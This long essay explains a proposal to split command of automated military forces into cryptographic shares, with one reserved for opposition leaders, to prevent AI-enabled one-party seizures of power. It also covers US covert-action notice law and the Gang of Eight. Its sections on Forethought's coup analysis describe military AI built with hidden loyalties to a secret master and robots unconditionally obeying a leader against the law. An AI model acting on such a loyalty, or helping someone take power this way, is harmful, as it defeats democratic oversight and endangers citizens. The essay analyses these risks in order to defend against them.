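# Giving opposition and minority-party leaders a share of military command authority

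## What a share of command is, and what problem it is meant to solve

A share of military command is the power to take part in authorizing orders to armed forces, but not to issue them alone. The idea matters most for an automated force, whose weapons and support systems carry out orders without soldiers who could refuse them. A state could divide the authority to command such a force into several secret pieces of a cryptographic key, called command shares, so that an order takes effect only when enough of the people holding them agree. It could reserve one or more shares for the opposition, the parties that do not control the executive. The aim would be to prevent a one-party seizure, in which the governing party or its leader uses the armed forces to take or keep power unlawfully.

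### Why seizing power has needed other people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers send troops to take key buildings and announce a new government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state strips away courts, legislators and other checks until the old legal order is gone. Venezuela is his main example. A one-party seizure is closer to an executive coup, though it could well end with troops in the streets.

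Both kinds depend on people going along. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains the success of military coups by what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so the plotters try to make victory look settled. They capture the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and the lack of any denial makes the claim believable. A tenth of an army may be enough if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think. In an established democracy, soldiers' expectations protect the government, because each soldier assumes that the others will stay loyal to the constitution.

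Refusal can also stop a leader who is already in office. In South Korea in 2024, some commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how automation could erode human influence over institutions, describes a slower restraint. A government cannot do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation would weaken both restraints. Developers could build government AI systems to be "unwaveringly obedient", as LawAI puts it, and such systems would have no fear of prosecution and no conscience.

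Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has never been a dependable check everywhere. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and soldiers carried out many of them. Automation threatens a protection that has worked well mostly in mature democracies, which are also the states where an organized opposition exists to hold a share of command.

### The Forethought argument

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They observe that even dictators rely on others, and then suppose AI systems that can replace soldiers completely. If those systems obeyed the leader, he or she would have no soldiers to win over. Military competition pushes states to adopt such systems, and a war scare may make them hurry. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to insist that the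 systems follow his or her orders. In one of the paper's scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program such robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

This could work even if only part of the army were automated. A few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Davidson thinks that a plotter who controlled a tenth of the machines could succeed if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A scheme of command shares might therefore protect very little if it covered nine tenths of an automated force but left out a presidential guard.

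The strength of this argument depends partly on forecasts of how capable AI will become and how much autonomy militaries will give it. Forethought states that the danger comes from AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025, and that militaries will be cautious about full autonomy. If armed forces keep people at the points where force is applied, those people can still refuse orders, and the case for command shares is weaker.

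It also depends on whether AI systems could refuse unlawful orders themselves. The three authors want military AI to obey the law and reject such orders. If engineers could make it do so reliably, that would replace much of what soldiers' consent provides. But the authors see serious difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and a leader with good AI advisers could construct a justification that the machines accept. Requiring several people to approve an order leaves humans to judge whether it is lawful, and they can at least question an order to move troops toward the parliament.

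Forethought recommends that no single person be able to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and it sketches two ways to achieve this. The first keeps the existing hierarchy, with junior officers each commanding a small group of machines, so that a general can move a large force only by going through them. The second lets a large force act as a coordinated whole, but only after several people approve its orders. Bigger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvers, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Command shares are one way to implement the second design.

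These recommendations do not include giving opposition leaders shares of command. The passage on military orders mentions high-ranking officials and judges. Political parties appear in other recommendations, which include giving legislators, "including multiple people from all major parties", information about powerful AI projects, such as their capabilities and how people are using them. Another is to give representatives of all parties access to AI tools for political strategy if those tools are too risky to release publicly.

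Sharing command would also leave some routes to a coup open. Forethought describes four routes: a badly designed command structure, hidden loyalties that a developer has planted in the machines, hacking, and the secret construction of a new force. A split key helps with the first. A drone with a hidden loyalty could follow its real master's instructions without a valid signature, and Forethought relies on audits, computer security and several independent suppliers to guard against that.

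### How far armed forces have automated

By the summer of 2026 the US military was using AI heavily to find and process targets, with people still giving the orders. The main platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Just Security reports a sworn Pentagon declaration of June 2026 that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. The declaration, made in a lawsuit against Grok's developer, xAI, leaves open how closely anyone examined each target. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a *New Yorker* report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. That person can still refuse, but with 2,000 targets in four days may have little time to find a reason to.

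Weapons that select targets with less human involvement have so far operated mainly in narrow roles such as air defence. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes proposals to extend autonomous targeting to ground operations and cities, which is where a domestic seizure of power would take place.

American rules are unsettled. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it rests on a departmental directive, which, as Forethought points out, the government could rescind at any time. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covers a July bill that would write human oversight into statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human responsibility but largely endorses lethal autonomous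 weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The same bill would allow a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. A single headquarters for such systems would be an obvious place to install a split key, and without one it would put a great deal of automated force under one officer.

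This suggests that lawmakers are writing the rules for an army without soldiers before one exists, which is probably the easiest time to add a safeguard that a future president would dislike.

### How a split key would control a weapon

The cryptography builds on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. A weapon would store only the public key, so capturing the weapon would not give an enemy the means to command it.

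Secret sharing divides the private key. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people can use it. A straight line starts at a height of 7 and climbs by 3 with each step, so its height is 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. The president gets 10, the defence minister gets 13 and the opposition leader gets 16, and each is told which step their number belongs to. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One of them alone cannot, because a line through a single point could have started at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

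If the holders put the key back together to sign an order, anyone who saw the 7 could sign every later order alone. Threshold signing avoids this. Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Thetacrypt*: each holder uses a share to compute a partial result for one specific message, software verifies the partial results, and a final step combines enough of them into an ordinary signature. The complete key never has to exist in one place during signing. Some versions need only one round of communication, so the holders would not have to be connected at the same time.

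How the shares are created has political consequences. A trusted dealer can create the key and hand out the pieces, or the holders can generate it jointly, which Barbaraci and colleagues consider more secure but arguably more complex. If the dealer worked for the defence ministry and kept a copy of the key, the ministry could use it without the opposition's share.

Even under an honest two-of-three rule, the president and the defence minister, who normally belong to the same side, can authorize an order without the opposition leader. To give the opposition blocking power, meaning the ability to prevent authorization by withholding a share, the state would need to require a reserved share in every combination of holders who can authorize an order together. The full list of these combinations is called the access structure.

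The weapon's part of the process resembles the design for civilian robots in *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026). An operator signs a structured mission that names the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the region, the time window and the level of approval required. Separate software, called the gate, checks the signature and then compares each proposed action with those limits. A one-time number and an expiry date prevent anyone from reusing an old mission. The AI planner may suggest how to do the job but cannot expand its own authority. On a drone squadron, a similar gate could accept a signed order to patrol a border until Friday but reject a flight over the capital on Thursday because it falls outside the permitted region.

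That is an extrapolation from preliminary tests, and it does not prove that a military version would withstand a determined government with access to the hardware. As Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge, a signature also does not show that a mission is safe or well written, and it gives no protection against misuse if the signed terms are too broad. An opposition leader who signed an order to "restore public order nationwide" would have given up most of the protection the share was meant to provide.

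Giving a share of authority to a political opponent of the government is unfamiliar, but splitting authority in this way is otherwise quite ordinary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces US government guidance on two-person control as a defence against insiders, and suggests enforcing it by dividing cryptographic secrets. *Cryptographic Protocol for Multipart Missions Involving Two Independent and Distributed Decision Levels* (2017) offers a scheme for military missions that need two separate decisions, with proof afterwards of who did what.

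### Being told, being consulted, blocking and ordering

Opposition leaders can be involved in a military decision to very different degrees, and treating these degrees as the same causes much confusion. At the low end, leaders are only informed. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends briefing congressional leaders, including the House and Senate minority leaders, at least once a year on the president's guidance for using nuclear weapons. The best-known American arrangement of this kind is the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders of both parties who may be told about the most sensitive covert actions. A leader who knows about an operation can protest or start an inquiry, but the operation can still go ahead.

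Consultation adds a chance to change the decision-maker's mind. The president's military advisers have this role in nuclear decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may seek their advice, but if he decides to launch, they must transmit and carry out the order. The president, who alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, is the clearest case of someone with the power to order.

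The power to block an order is an intermediate share of command. Responsible Statecraft (2021) published a proposal under which a nuclear order would need the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Either could stop a launch but not start one. However, both might belong to the president's party, because the proposal selects them by office.

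A reserved share would normally let its holder block orders but not issue them. The holder would also learn of each order, because they would have to see it to sign it. They would not get the power to issue orders because an opposition leader who could move troops could also attempt a coup. This means the holder could not make a government defend the legislature against a mob, or recall forces already acting on a valid signature. Short expiry dates would help with recall, because the government would have to come back for consent. Forethought separately suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons under human control. Whoever held that switch could halt an operation already under way, which is a larger power than a reserved share and would need its own justification.

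### The nearest existing proposals

There is no known case of a state giving opposition leaders a share of military command, and no known published proposal to do so. Forethought's later list of policy ideas mentions "multi-party authorization schemes" alongside a limit on how much autonomous force one human can command. The phrase is misleading here because it comes from computer security, where a "party" is any participant in a procedure, so three generals would count as three parties.

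Current American bills on military AI mostly leave approval to the executive branch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior Defense Department approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorization, according to MeriTalk. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft asked what Gillibrand's bill would achieve if an undersecretary of defense could approve such uses. The objection is especially strong when the aim is to prevent one party from seizing power, because an undersecretary serves the administration that the rule is supposed to restrain.

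LawAI compares powerful government AI systems with the senior officials whom the Senate must confirm, and argues for a stronger congressional check on these systems. That would let legislators examine a system's design before the government deployed it, whereas a command share applies to each order afterwards. The two checks could be used together. But if Congress approved systems by majority vote, the opposition would have no power to block one when the president's party controlled Congress.

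## The argument for dividing command by party as well as by branch

A state could divide command of an automated force without mentioning parties at all. It could give one share to the president, one to the Speaker of the House and one to the majority leader of the Senate, and require all three for any order. A single good election for the president's party would then put every share on the same side. The case for reserving a share for the opposition starts from this weakness and has three premises:

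1. Officials of the same party tend to act together, even when they sit in different branches of government.
2. When one party controls the presidency and both chambers, shares spread across those offices may therefore all serve that party.
3. Only a share that belongs to a party out of power stays out of the winners' hands however many offices they win.

If all this is true, a state that wants to prevent a one-party seizure has to make the reserved share indispensable.

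In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that party loyalty outweighs loyalty to an institution. James Madison had expected ambitious people in each branch to check those in the others, so that members of Congress would defend Congress against any president. Levinson and Pildes answered that party lines "predict political behavior better than branch ones". On their account, the branches compete when different parties run them and cooperate when one party runs them all. In a 2007 lecture, summarized in The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes likewise argued that competition between parties is the central dynamic of government.

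### How far parties act together

In Congress, members of the same party usually vote together. The legal scholar David Fontana (2009), in *Government in Opposition*, reports that party-line voting rose over about forty years from around 40 percent of the time to nearly 75 percent. He adds that under unified government, the president and Congress agreed on policy close to 95 percent of the time. Pildes (2011), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, writes that the parties had not been so far apart since the late nineteenth century.

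These figures come mostly from ordinary legislation, though, and members may be less willing to support a coup. A senator who supports the president on taxes may still refuse to sign an order sending drones to the Capitol. But members now risk more by breaking with their party. As Fontana describes, party leaders have more say than they used to over who chairs committees, and they raise money for members' campaigns. A Speaker from the president's party would have more reason to go along with the president than a Speaker from the other party.

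Gregory Elinson doubts that party labels are enough to predict who will check a president. He finds that legislative majorities facing a president of the other party have not mounted a sustained defence of Congress's powers, and he attributes much of this to disagreement within parties. Balkinization's *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) gives the example of House Democrats, whose disagreement over impeaching Donald Trump delayed the inquiry for many months and limited the charges.

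This weakens the case for a reserved share less than it might seem, because impeachment requires a majority to act together, while one person can withhold a share by doing nothing. A divided opposition might still press its leader to sign, but the president would no longer benefit simply because his opponents could not agree. Divisions within the governing party are also a reason to think that shares held by its members have some value.

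The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) distinguishes partisan resistance to a president from the defence of Congress as an institution, and treats it as a breakdown when members care about limits on the executive only if the other party holds the White House. A share of command reserved for the opposition could work even with such members. It would change hands whenever the presidency changed parties, so its holder would always have a partisan reason to scrutinise orders, but would have the same reason to refuse good ones.

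### When one party can hold every share

In the United States, whether dividing command by branch also divides it between parties depends on the election. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues that the notable checks on Trump would not have happened if his party had controlled Congress throughout. In a British-style parliament, dividing command by branch would almost never divide it between parties. In 1997 Labour won 44 percent of the vote and 418 of 658 seats in the House of Commons, which also gave it the premiership. Dividing command between the prime minister and the leader of the Commons majority would have left all of it with Labour. Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract posted by Election Law Blog, extends the point about parties to all forms of government and adds that the voting system matters. Proportional representation often produces coalitions,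 so command may be shared between parties, although coalition partners can also act together.

A share of command could instead go to a judge. New America is sceptical, because the Supreme Court justices who opposed Trump's travel ban were mainly liberals. Fontana calls courts "winner-related institutions", because election winners usually choose the judges. In Argentina, President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five justices to nine, which let him appoint a majority. Winning control of a court usually takes longer than winning a legislature, so giving a judge a share could be valuable soon after one party sweeps an election, but much less so after that party has ruled for a decade.

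An independent officer's share of command could survive a sweep, as a party's share can, if the officer were chosen the way Germany chooses constitutional judges. Their election requires a two-thirds vote, and in practice the major parties each get to choose some of them. An officer chosen this way could remain independent through any landslide short of two thirds. The advantage of a share reserved for a party is that it moves automatically to the losing side after each election, and the winners do not have to agree on anyone. But a reserved share also fails if the government can keep its serious opponents off the ballot, as Fontana says happened to Garry Kasparov in Russia.

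### Fontana's case for letting losers govern

Fontana distinguishes winners' powers from losers' powers. Winners' powers let their holder use the state to order and coerce, for example by passing a law or running a ministry, while losers' powers let their holder dissent, delay or block. The difference is one of degree, since senators who can filibuster a bill can also bargain over what goes into it. Constitutions have traditionally given winners' powers only to people who won an election or were appointed by someone who did. Under what Fontana calls "government in opposition", the losing party also gets some of these powers. In one of his opening examples, Barack Obama would have had to make John McCain his secretary of defense after beating him in the 2008 election. Under Fontana's plan for the United States, the opposition party itself would choose who filled the post.

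He wants losers to have more than a right to block because he doubts that winners will respect that right. A leader who controls the "purse and the sword", the state's money and armed force, can cut back the losers' rights or ignore them, and the losers have no army or courts of their own to enforce those rights. If a statute required the opposition's consent before the government used automated forces at home, and the machines obeyed the president without it, the opposition would have a strong legal case but little other recourse.

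A reserved share avoids part of this problem. It is a losers' power by Fontana's definitions, but it does not need an army to enforce it, because the weapons themselves would reject an unsigned order. The government's control of funding is a harder problem, since it could buy other weapons that do not check signatures.

South Africa is one of Fontana's main examples of election losers serving in the executive. Its interim constitution entitled every party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to name an executive deputy president. In 1994 the African National Congress (ANC) won 252 seats and the National Party, which had governed under apartheid, won 82. Thabo Mbeki and F.W. de Klerk became deputy presidents under Nelson Mandela. The post gave de Klerk a role in developing policy and in decisions about the cabinet, and he used it to press for positions that the ANC opposed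 on language rights, education and affirmative action. The permanent constitution dropped the guarantee. Fontana attributes this to the country having come through the years when its democracy was most at risk.

So a movement that has won a landslide can tolerate its old rival in the executive, at least during a negotiated transition. But this is weak evidence about control of armed force. De Klerk could argue and obstruct, but none of the powers that Fontana lists allowed him to stop an order to the army. The guarantee was also fragile, since the National Party would have had no claim to the post if it had won three fewer seats.

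Fontana might well object to a reserved share of command. He opposes mutual vetoes, which he blames for paralysis in Cyprus under the 1960 constitution. He prefers his own rules partly because they still let a determined majority get its way. But a share that a president could override would be useless against a president attempting a coup. Fontana's theory supports giving power to a party rather than to an office, but defenders of command shares need a separate argument for making the veto final.

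### Stalemate and disloyal oppositions

Fontana has several replies to the worry that his rules would paralyse government. A country can adjust the number of rules, and he would apply the American ones only under unified government. The majority can work around a decision it dislikes. Voters also tend to blame every party that takes part in governing, which gives the losers a reason to get things done. He cites the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that the United States enacts no less major legislation under divided government.

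Most of this does not carry over well to military command. A command share has to prevent leaders from working around the opposition. Voters can punish a party for blocking a popular law, but they may never learn that its leader refused to sign a secret order. Mayhew's evidence concerns laws, which Congress can take up again next session, but a delayed military order may be worthless by the next morning.

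Applying the rule only under unified government is more promising, because when another party controls the House, the Speaker's share already belongs to the president's opponents. But the cutoff would be awkward, since a party one seat short of controlling the Senate could avoid the reserved share while governing with the help of a friendly independent.

Fontana calls the danger of giving power to a party that wants to destroy democracy the "Weimar problem". The Nazis were still a minority party when they joined a governing coalition, and they used their ministries to eliminate their opponents. He answers that some countries ban such parties or require an oath, and that a party with a stake in government often becomes more moderate. He accepts that this does not always happen. In mid-twentieth-century Colombia, Liberals and Conservatives each hoped that the other's government would collapse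 and that the constitution would collapse too.

For the United States, Fontana largely sets the problem aside because neither major party promised to overthrow the Constitution. Advocates of command shares can't do the same, because they assume that a governing party might attempt to seize power, and the party now in opposition may have governed before.

A reserved share of command only lets a party block action, so a disloyal party could not use it to act the way the Nazis used their ministries. But the party could still stop the government from defending parliament against the party's own supporters. Banning disloyal parties from holding the share would help only if someone other than the government decided which parties were disloyal.

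### Whether a majority could simply repeal it

Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar whom Fontana quotes, studied rules that let a minority change the status quo. He warned that the minority's decisions may be "chronically unstable" because later majorities can reverse them. A majority may also be able to repeal the rule itself.

Fontana replies that reversal is often harder than it looks. The public gets used to the new arrangement, and overruling the minority can come to seem unfair. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can decide to hear a case, and the other five hardly ever vote to throw it out. Some uses of power are also irreversible. In 2006 a British parliamentary committee with a Conservative chairman exposed failures in the release of foreign prisoners, and the Labour home secretary lost his job. Nothing Labour did to the committee afterwards could have made the information secret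 again.

The legal form of an opposition's rights also affects how well they last. British opposition parties receive public money under statute, and that support has lasted and grown. The twice-weekly questioning of the prime minister was only a custom, and Tony Blair cut it to once a week when he took office. But Fontana concedes that a large and bold enough majority can repeal any of these rules.

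The possibility of repeal is a serious weakness of a reserved share, because a party planning to seize power is likely to be bold enough to attempt it. Engineers could make repeal harder by building weapons that accept a new public key only if the existing holders, including the opposition, sign the change. Technicians with physical access might still replace the hardware. Writing the reserved share into the constitution would help where an amendment requires more votes than the governing party has.

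Repeal would at least take time and be hard to hide. A president who asked the legislature to abolish the opposition's share would warn others of what he might do next. That warning would be useful only if someone could still act on it, which is an argument for adopting the rule while courts, voters and human soldiers can respond to it.

### Whom the voters chose

The democratic objection is that voters chose one person to command the armed forces, and sharing command would let someone they rejected overrule that person. Fontana answers a version of this objection from supporters of a "unitary executive", who want everyone exercising executive power to answer to the president so that voters know whom to blame. He replies that the president could still dismiss an opposition cabinet member, so voters could hold the president responsible for keeping that member and blame the opposition party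 for what the member did.

Letting the president dismiss the holder of the reserved share of command would not work, because the president would do so before giving the order the holder was meant to block.

Fontana also argues that losing parties deserve more influence than they usually get, because they often lose by very little. A German party that finished one vote behind would have almost no chance of enacting its own laws. This is a fair argument for more influence, but it does not obviously justify giving a complete veto to a party that won 48 percent of the vote.

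The opposition could have the right to block a narrow class of orders without having the right to govern. The winner of an election would still decide whether to fight a war, where to station forces and how much to spend on them. The opposition's consent would be needed only for orders such as sending automated forces against the legislature, the courts or the people running an election. Voters would lose very little, because electing a president does not authorize him to cancel the next election.

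It is hard to decide which orders should require the losing party's consent. If an armed mob occupied a state capitol, the government might have an excellent reason to send in machines, and the losing party's leader could block the order. A president planning to seize power could also begin with orders that do not require consent, such as an exercise near the capital or the transfer of loyal units from a border. Requiring consent for those preparations too would give the losing party a veto over much of ordinary defence.

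## The Gang of Eight: what opposition leaders are told and what they cannot stop

The Gang of Eight, four congressional leaders from each major party, is the nearest existing model for sharing knowledge of secret operations across party lines, but it is a much less useful model for sharing authority because the president only has to inform its members. The law behind it also doesn't cover ordinary military action, so the Trump administration was following custom when it called the eight before bombing Iran in February 2026.

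### From the president's finding to the eight

Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets out the procedure for notifying the Gang of Eight of covert actions. These actions are meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role.

The president must first make a finding, a written decision that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and indicate whether outsiders will help. It may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute, or approve an action after the fact. If there is no time to write a finding, officials must record the president's decision when he makes it and write the finding within 48 hours.

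Under section 3094, agencies may not spend money on a covert action until the president has signed or otherwise issued a finding. An objection from a congressional leader has no legal consequence.

Normally the president reports the finding in writing to the full House and Senate intelligence committees, after approving it and before the action begins. He may limit access if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". He makes that judgement himself, and nobody has to confirm it. The finding then goes to the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairman and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. (The ranking member is the committee's senior member from the smaller party.)

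A president who limits notice to the eight must give written reasons for doing so. He must tell the other committee members that a finding exists which only the leaders have seen, and give them a general description of it. He must also notify the eight in writing of any significant change to the operation. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all committee members or send the eight a new statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and there is no limit on renewals, so he can restrict access indefinitely if he keeps submitting reasons.

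The two committee chairmen receive a signed copy of the finding. Under unified government, both belong to the president's party, so the opposition's four members may learn what is in the finding but are not guaranteed a signed copy.

The president may also tell nobody in advance, but he must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* interprets this as preventing him from limiting the later report to the eight leaders, so he would have to tell more people than if he had notified only those leaders in advance.

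The meaning of "timely" remains disputed. In 1991 the House and Senate negotiators who settled the current wording took it to mean within a few days. President George H.W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that timetable but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay lasted more than a few days, but neither man's assurance binds later presidents.

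### Why the split is always four to four

The eight offices form four pairs, each with one member from a chamber's majority party and one from its minority. In a two-party Congress, the group therefore always has four Republicans and four Democrats, though elections can change which party holds the senior post in each pair.

Each party holds four of the Gang of Eight's seats no matter who controls Congress, as the 2026 elections show. At the start of the year, according to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?* (2026), Republicans Mike Johnson, John Thune, Rick Crawford and Tom Cotton held the majority offices, and Democrats Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer, Jim Himes and Mark Warner held the minority ones. Democrats won both chambers on November 3 (Curlee, *After Good Faith*, 2026), so when the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will take the four majority offices and Republicans the four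 minority ones. If each party had won one chamber, each would have had two majority offices and two minority ones.

The pairing includes both parties automatically, so designers of command shares don't have to decide which party is the opposition. A share reserved for "the Senate minority leader" would be much less reliable, because the opposition would lose it on winning a Senate majority. From January 2027, it would belong to a Republican under a Republican president.

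The balance assumes a two-party legislature, so a third party that took one of the offices would upset it. Section 3093 also lets the president include other congressional leaders, so he could brief five members of his own party and four of the other. That hardly matters while the recipients are only briefed, but if an authorization depended on how many of them approved, the president's power to add members would have to be removed.

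### How Congress came to accept notice without consent

The Gang of Eight arrangement dates from the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian students overran the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a force to rescue the Americans held there. The force abandoned the mission after three helicopters developed mechanical trouble, and a helicopter then collided with a refuelling plane, killing some of the rescuers. Carter had not told the intelligence committees beforehand because he feared a leak. He had some reason to worry, because a 1974 law required the executive to report CIA covert operations to as many as eight committees.

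Birch Bayh, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was furious. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* quotes him complaining that it "would have been so easy to tell us". Most of his colleagues sympathised with Carter, and one senior Republican said that telling more people put more lives in danger. Bayh suggested that future presidents notify a special group of five or seven, so that somebody in Congress would know, and later that year Congress settled on a group of eight.

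The same 1980 law gave congressional leaders no veto over the covert actions they were told about. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision that a covert action could start without Congress's approval. Under the present version, in section 3091 of the U.S. Code, the reporting duties cannot be read as "requiring the approval of the congressional intelligence committees" before an intelligence activity begins. Baker was then the Senate minority leader under a Democratic president, so he was turning down a power he might have held himself. Opposition leaders do not necessarily want to share responsibility for the government's secret operations.

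The law's sponsors did expect the eight to control when the full committees were told. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said that the leaders would decide this under procedures that the committees would write. But the committees' rules do not appear to contain such procedures. According to members of Congress cited by the Congressional Research Service, whatever procedures did develop came at the executive's insistence.

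Congress revisited the notice rules in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. In the explanatory statement accompanying the law, negotiators wrote that presidents should limit notice to the eight only for an action of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know of it. They expected presidents to be just as strict about who knew within the executive branch. The law itself does not include the phrase about risk to life.

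The most serious attempt to take the decision to limit briefings away from the president came in 2009, when the House Intelligence Committee voted to replace the Gang of Eight provision with procedures written by the two intelligence committees. In July the White House warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee preferred to keep the Gang of Eight under tighter rules, and the House gave way. The resulting 2010 law required written reasons for limiting notice and added the 180-day review.

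Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers at the time, yet a House committee with a Democratic majority tried to take power from the president. The dispute is a small exception to the view that officials side with their party over their branch. It is also a warning that such attempts can fail, because the president kept the decision.

### What a briefed leader can do

Being notified does give members some influence. They can object in private, and an administration may think harder about an operation that senior members of Congress oppose. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who served on the House Intelligence Committee, said he once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. He had little patience for colleagues who claimed there was nothing they could have done.

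The leaders can also try to cut off money, but this takes time. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve that Congress has already filled, so it needs no new funding approval to begin. It generally has to ask Congress to refill the reserve each year, and the eight could urge the intelligence committees to refuse. A refusal might end a programme that runs for years, but an operation that lasts one night would be over before the request reached Congress.

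Both kinds of influence depend on understanding the briefing. In a letter to Bush in January 2006, Representative Jane Harman complained that members in restricted briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they had heard with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said the Bush administration had not let him bring legal counsel or subject experts.

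The best-known example is a letter from July 2003 by Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Just after a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He released his copy of the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme, and complained in a statement that the executive had never given the briefed members a chance to approve or disapprove it.

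Section 3093 did not govern those briefings because the surveillance programme collected intelligence and was not a covert action. They followed a looser practice called the "Gang of Four", in which the executive briefs only the leaders of the two intelligence committees. The practice has no basis in statute, and the silence expected of its members also seems to rest largely on custom. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute restricts how the committee leaders share such information with their own committee members. Bayh and Barry Goldwater, the committee's senior Republican, kept some secrets to themselves and passed others on to the full committee. But a leader who ignores the executive's conditions may worry that it will share less next time.

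Rockefeller's position would have been worse if he had held a share of command authority and the programme had needed his consent. He would have had to either approve something he did not understand or block it because he did not understand it. Approving it would have made his share useless as a check, while blocking it would have let the government fairly complain that the opposition was stopping operations out of ignorance.

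### Legal duty and custom in military operations

The statute's definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. Openly acknowledged air strikes fall outside it for another reason, since the government isn't hiding its role. Other laws, above all the War Powers Resolution of 1973, may require the president to report such operations to Congress, but section 3093 gives the eight no right to hear about them first.

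It is not always easy to distinguish a covert action from a traditional military activity. The Congressional Research Service classes Carter's rescue attempt as a covert action, but a similar raid might now count as a traditional military activity. If so, the president would not have to notify the Gang of Eight, which Congress created in response to Carter's attempt.

Congress has also accepted that the executive may sometimes keep military details from the intelligence committees. The statute limits its reporting duties to protect "exceptionally sensitive matters". According to the 1991 congressional report, this phrase covers operational details of military deployments, which the committees do not routinely need. Someone with a share of command would need those details to tell whether troops were going on a border patrol or moving on the capital.

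### Who heard what in 2025 and 2026

The administration gave Republican leaders more notice than Democrats before the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to press accounts at the time, the Republican leaders, Johnson and Thune, knew in advance. Schumer got a brief call with few details shortly before the attack, and Himes and Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, heard only afterwards. Shane (2025) reports in *US strikes on Iran draw support from GOP leaders, concerns from Dems* that congressional Democrats immediately condemned the strikes while key Republicans backed them.

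That autumn US forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said were carrying drugs. The attacks had begun in early September. In late October Warner protested that the administration had briefed Republican senators on the strikes and shut Democrats out. Leaders of both parties received a briefing in early November, and the eight had another in December. These briefings let the opposition question a campaign already under way, and their order suggests that the administration saw notifying both parties as optional.

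In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Mint dates the Gang of Eight's briefing to January 5, after the operation, so the group's four opposition members could not have used it to argue against the raid.

The eight had more warning of the attack on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. They received a detailed briefing on possible military action earlier that week, on February 24 according to Mint, or on February 25 according to Geo News' *What is 'Gang of Eight'?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called all eight before the attack and reached seven, according to a White House statement reported in Mediaite's *WH Says 'Gang of Eight' Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*.

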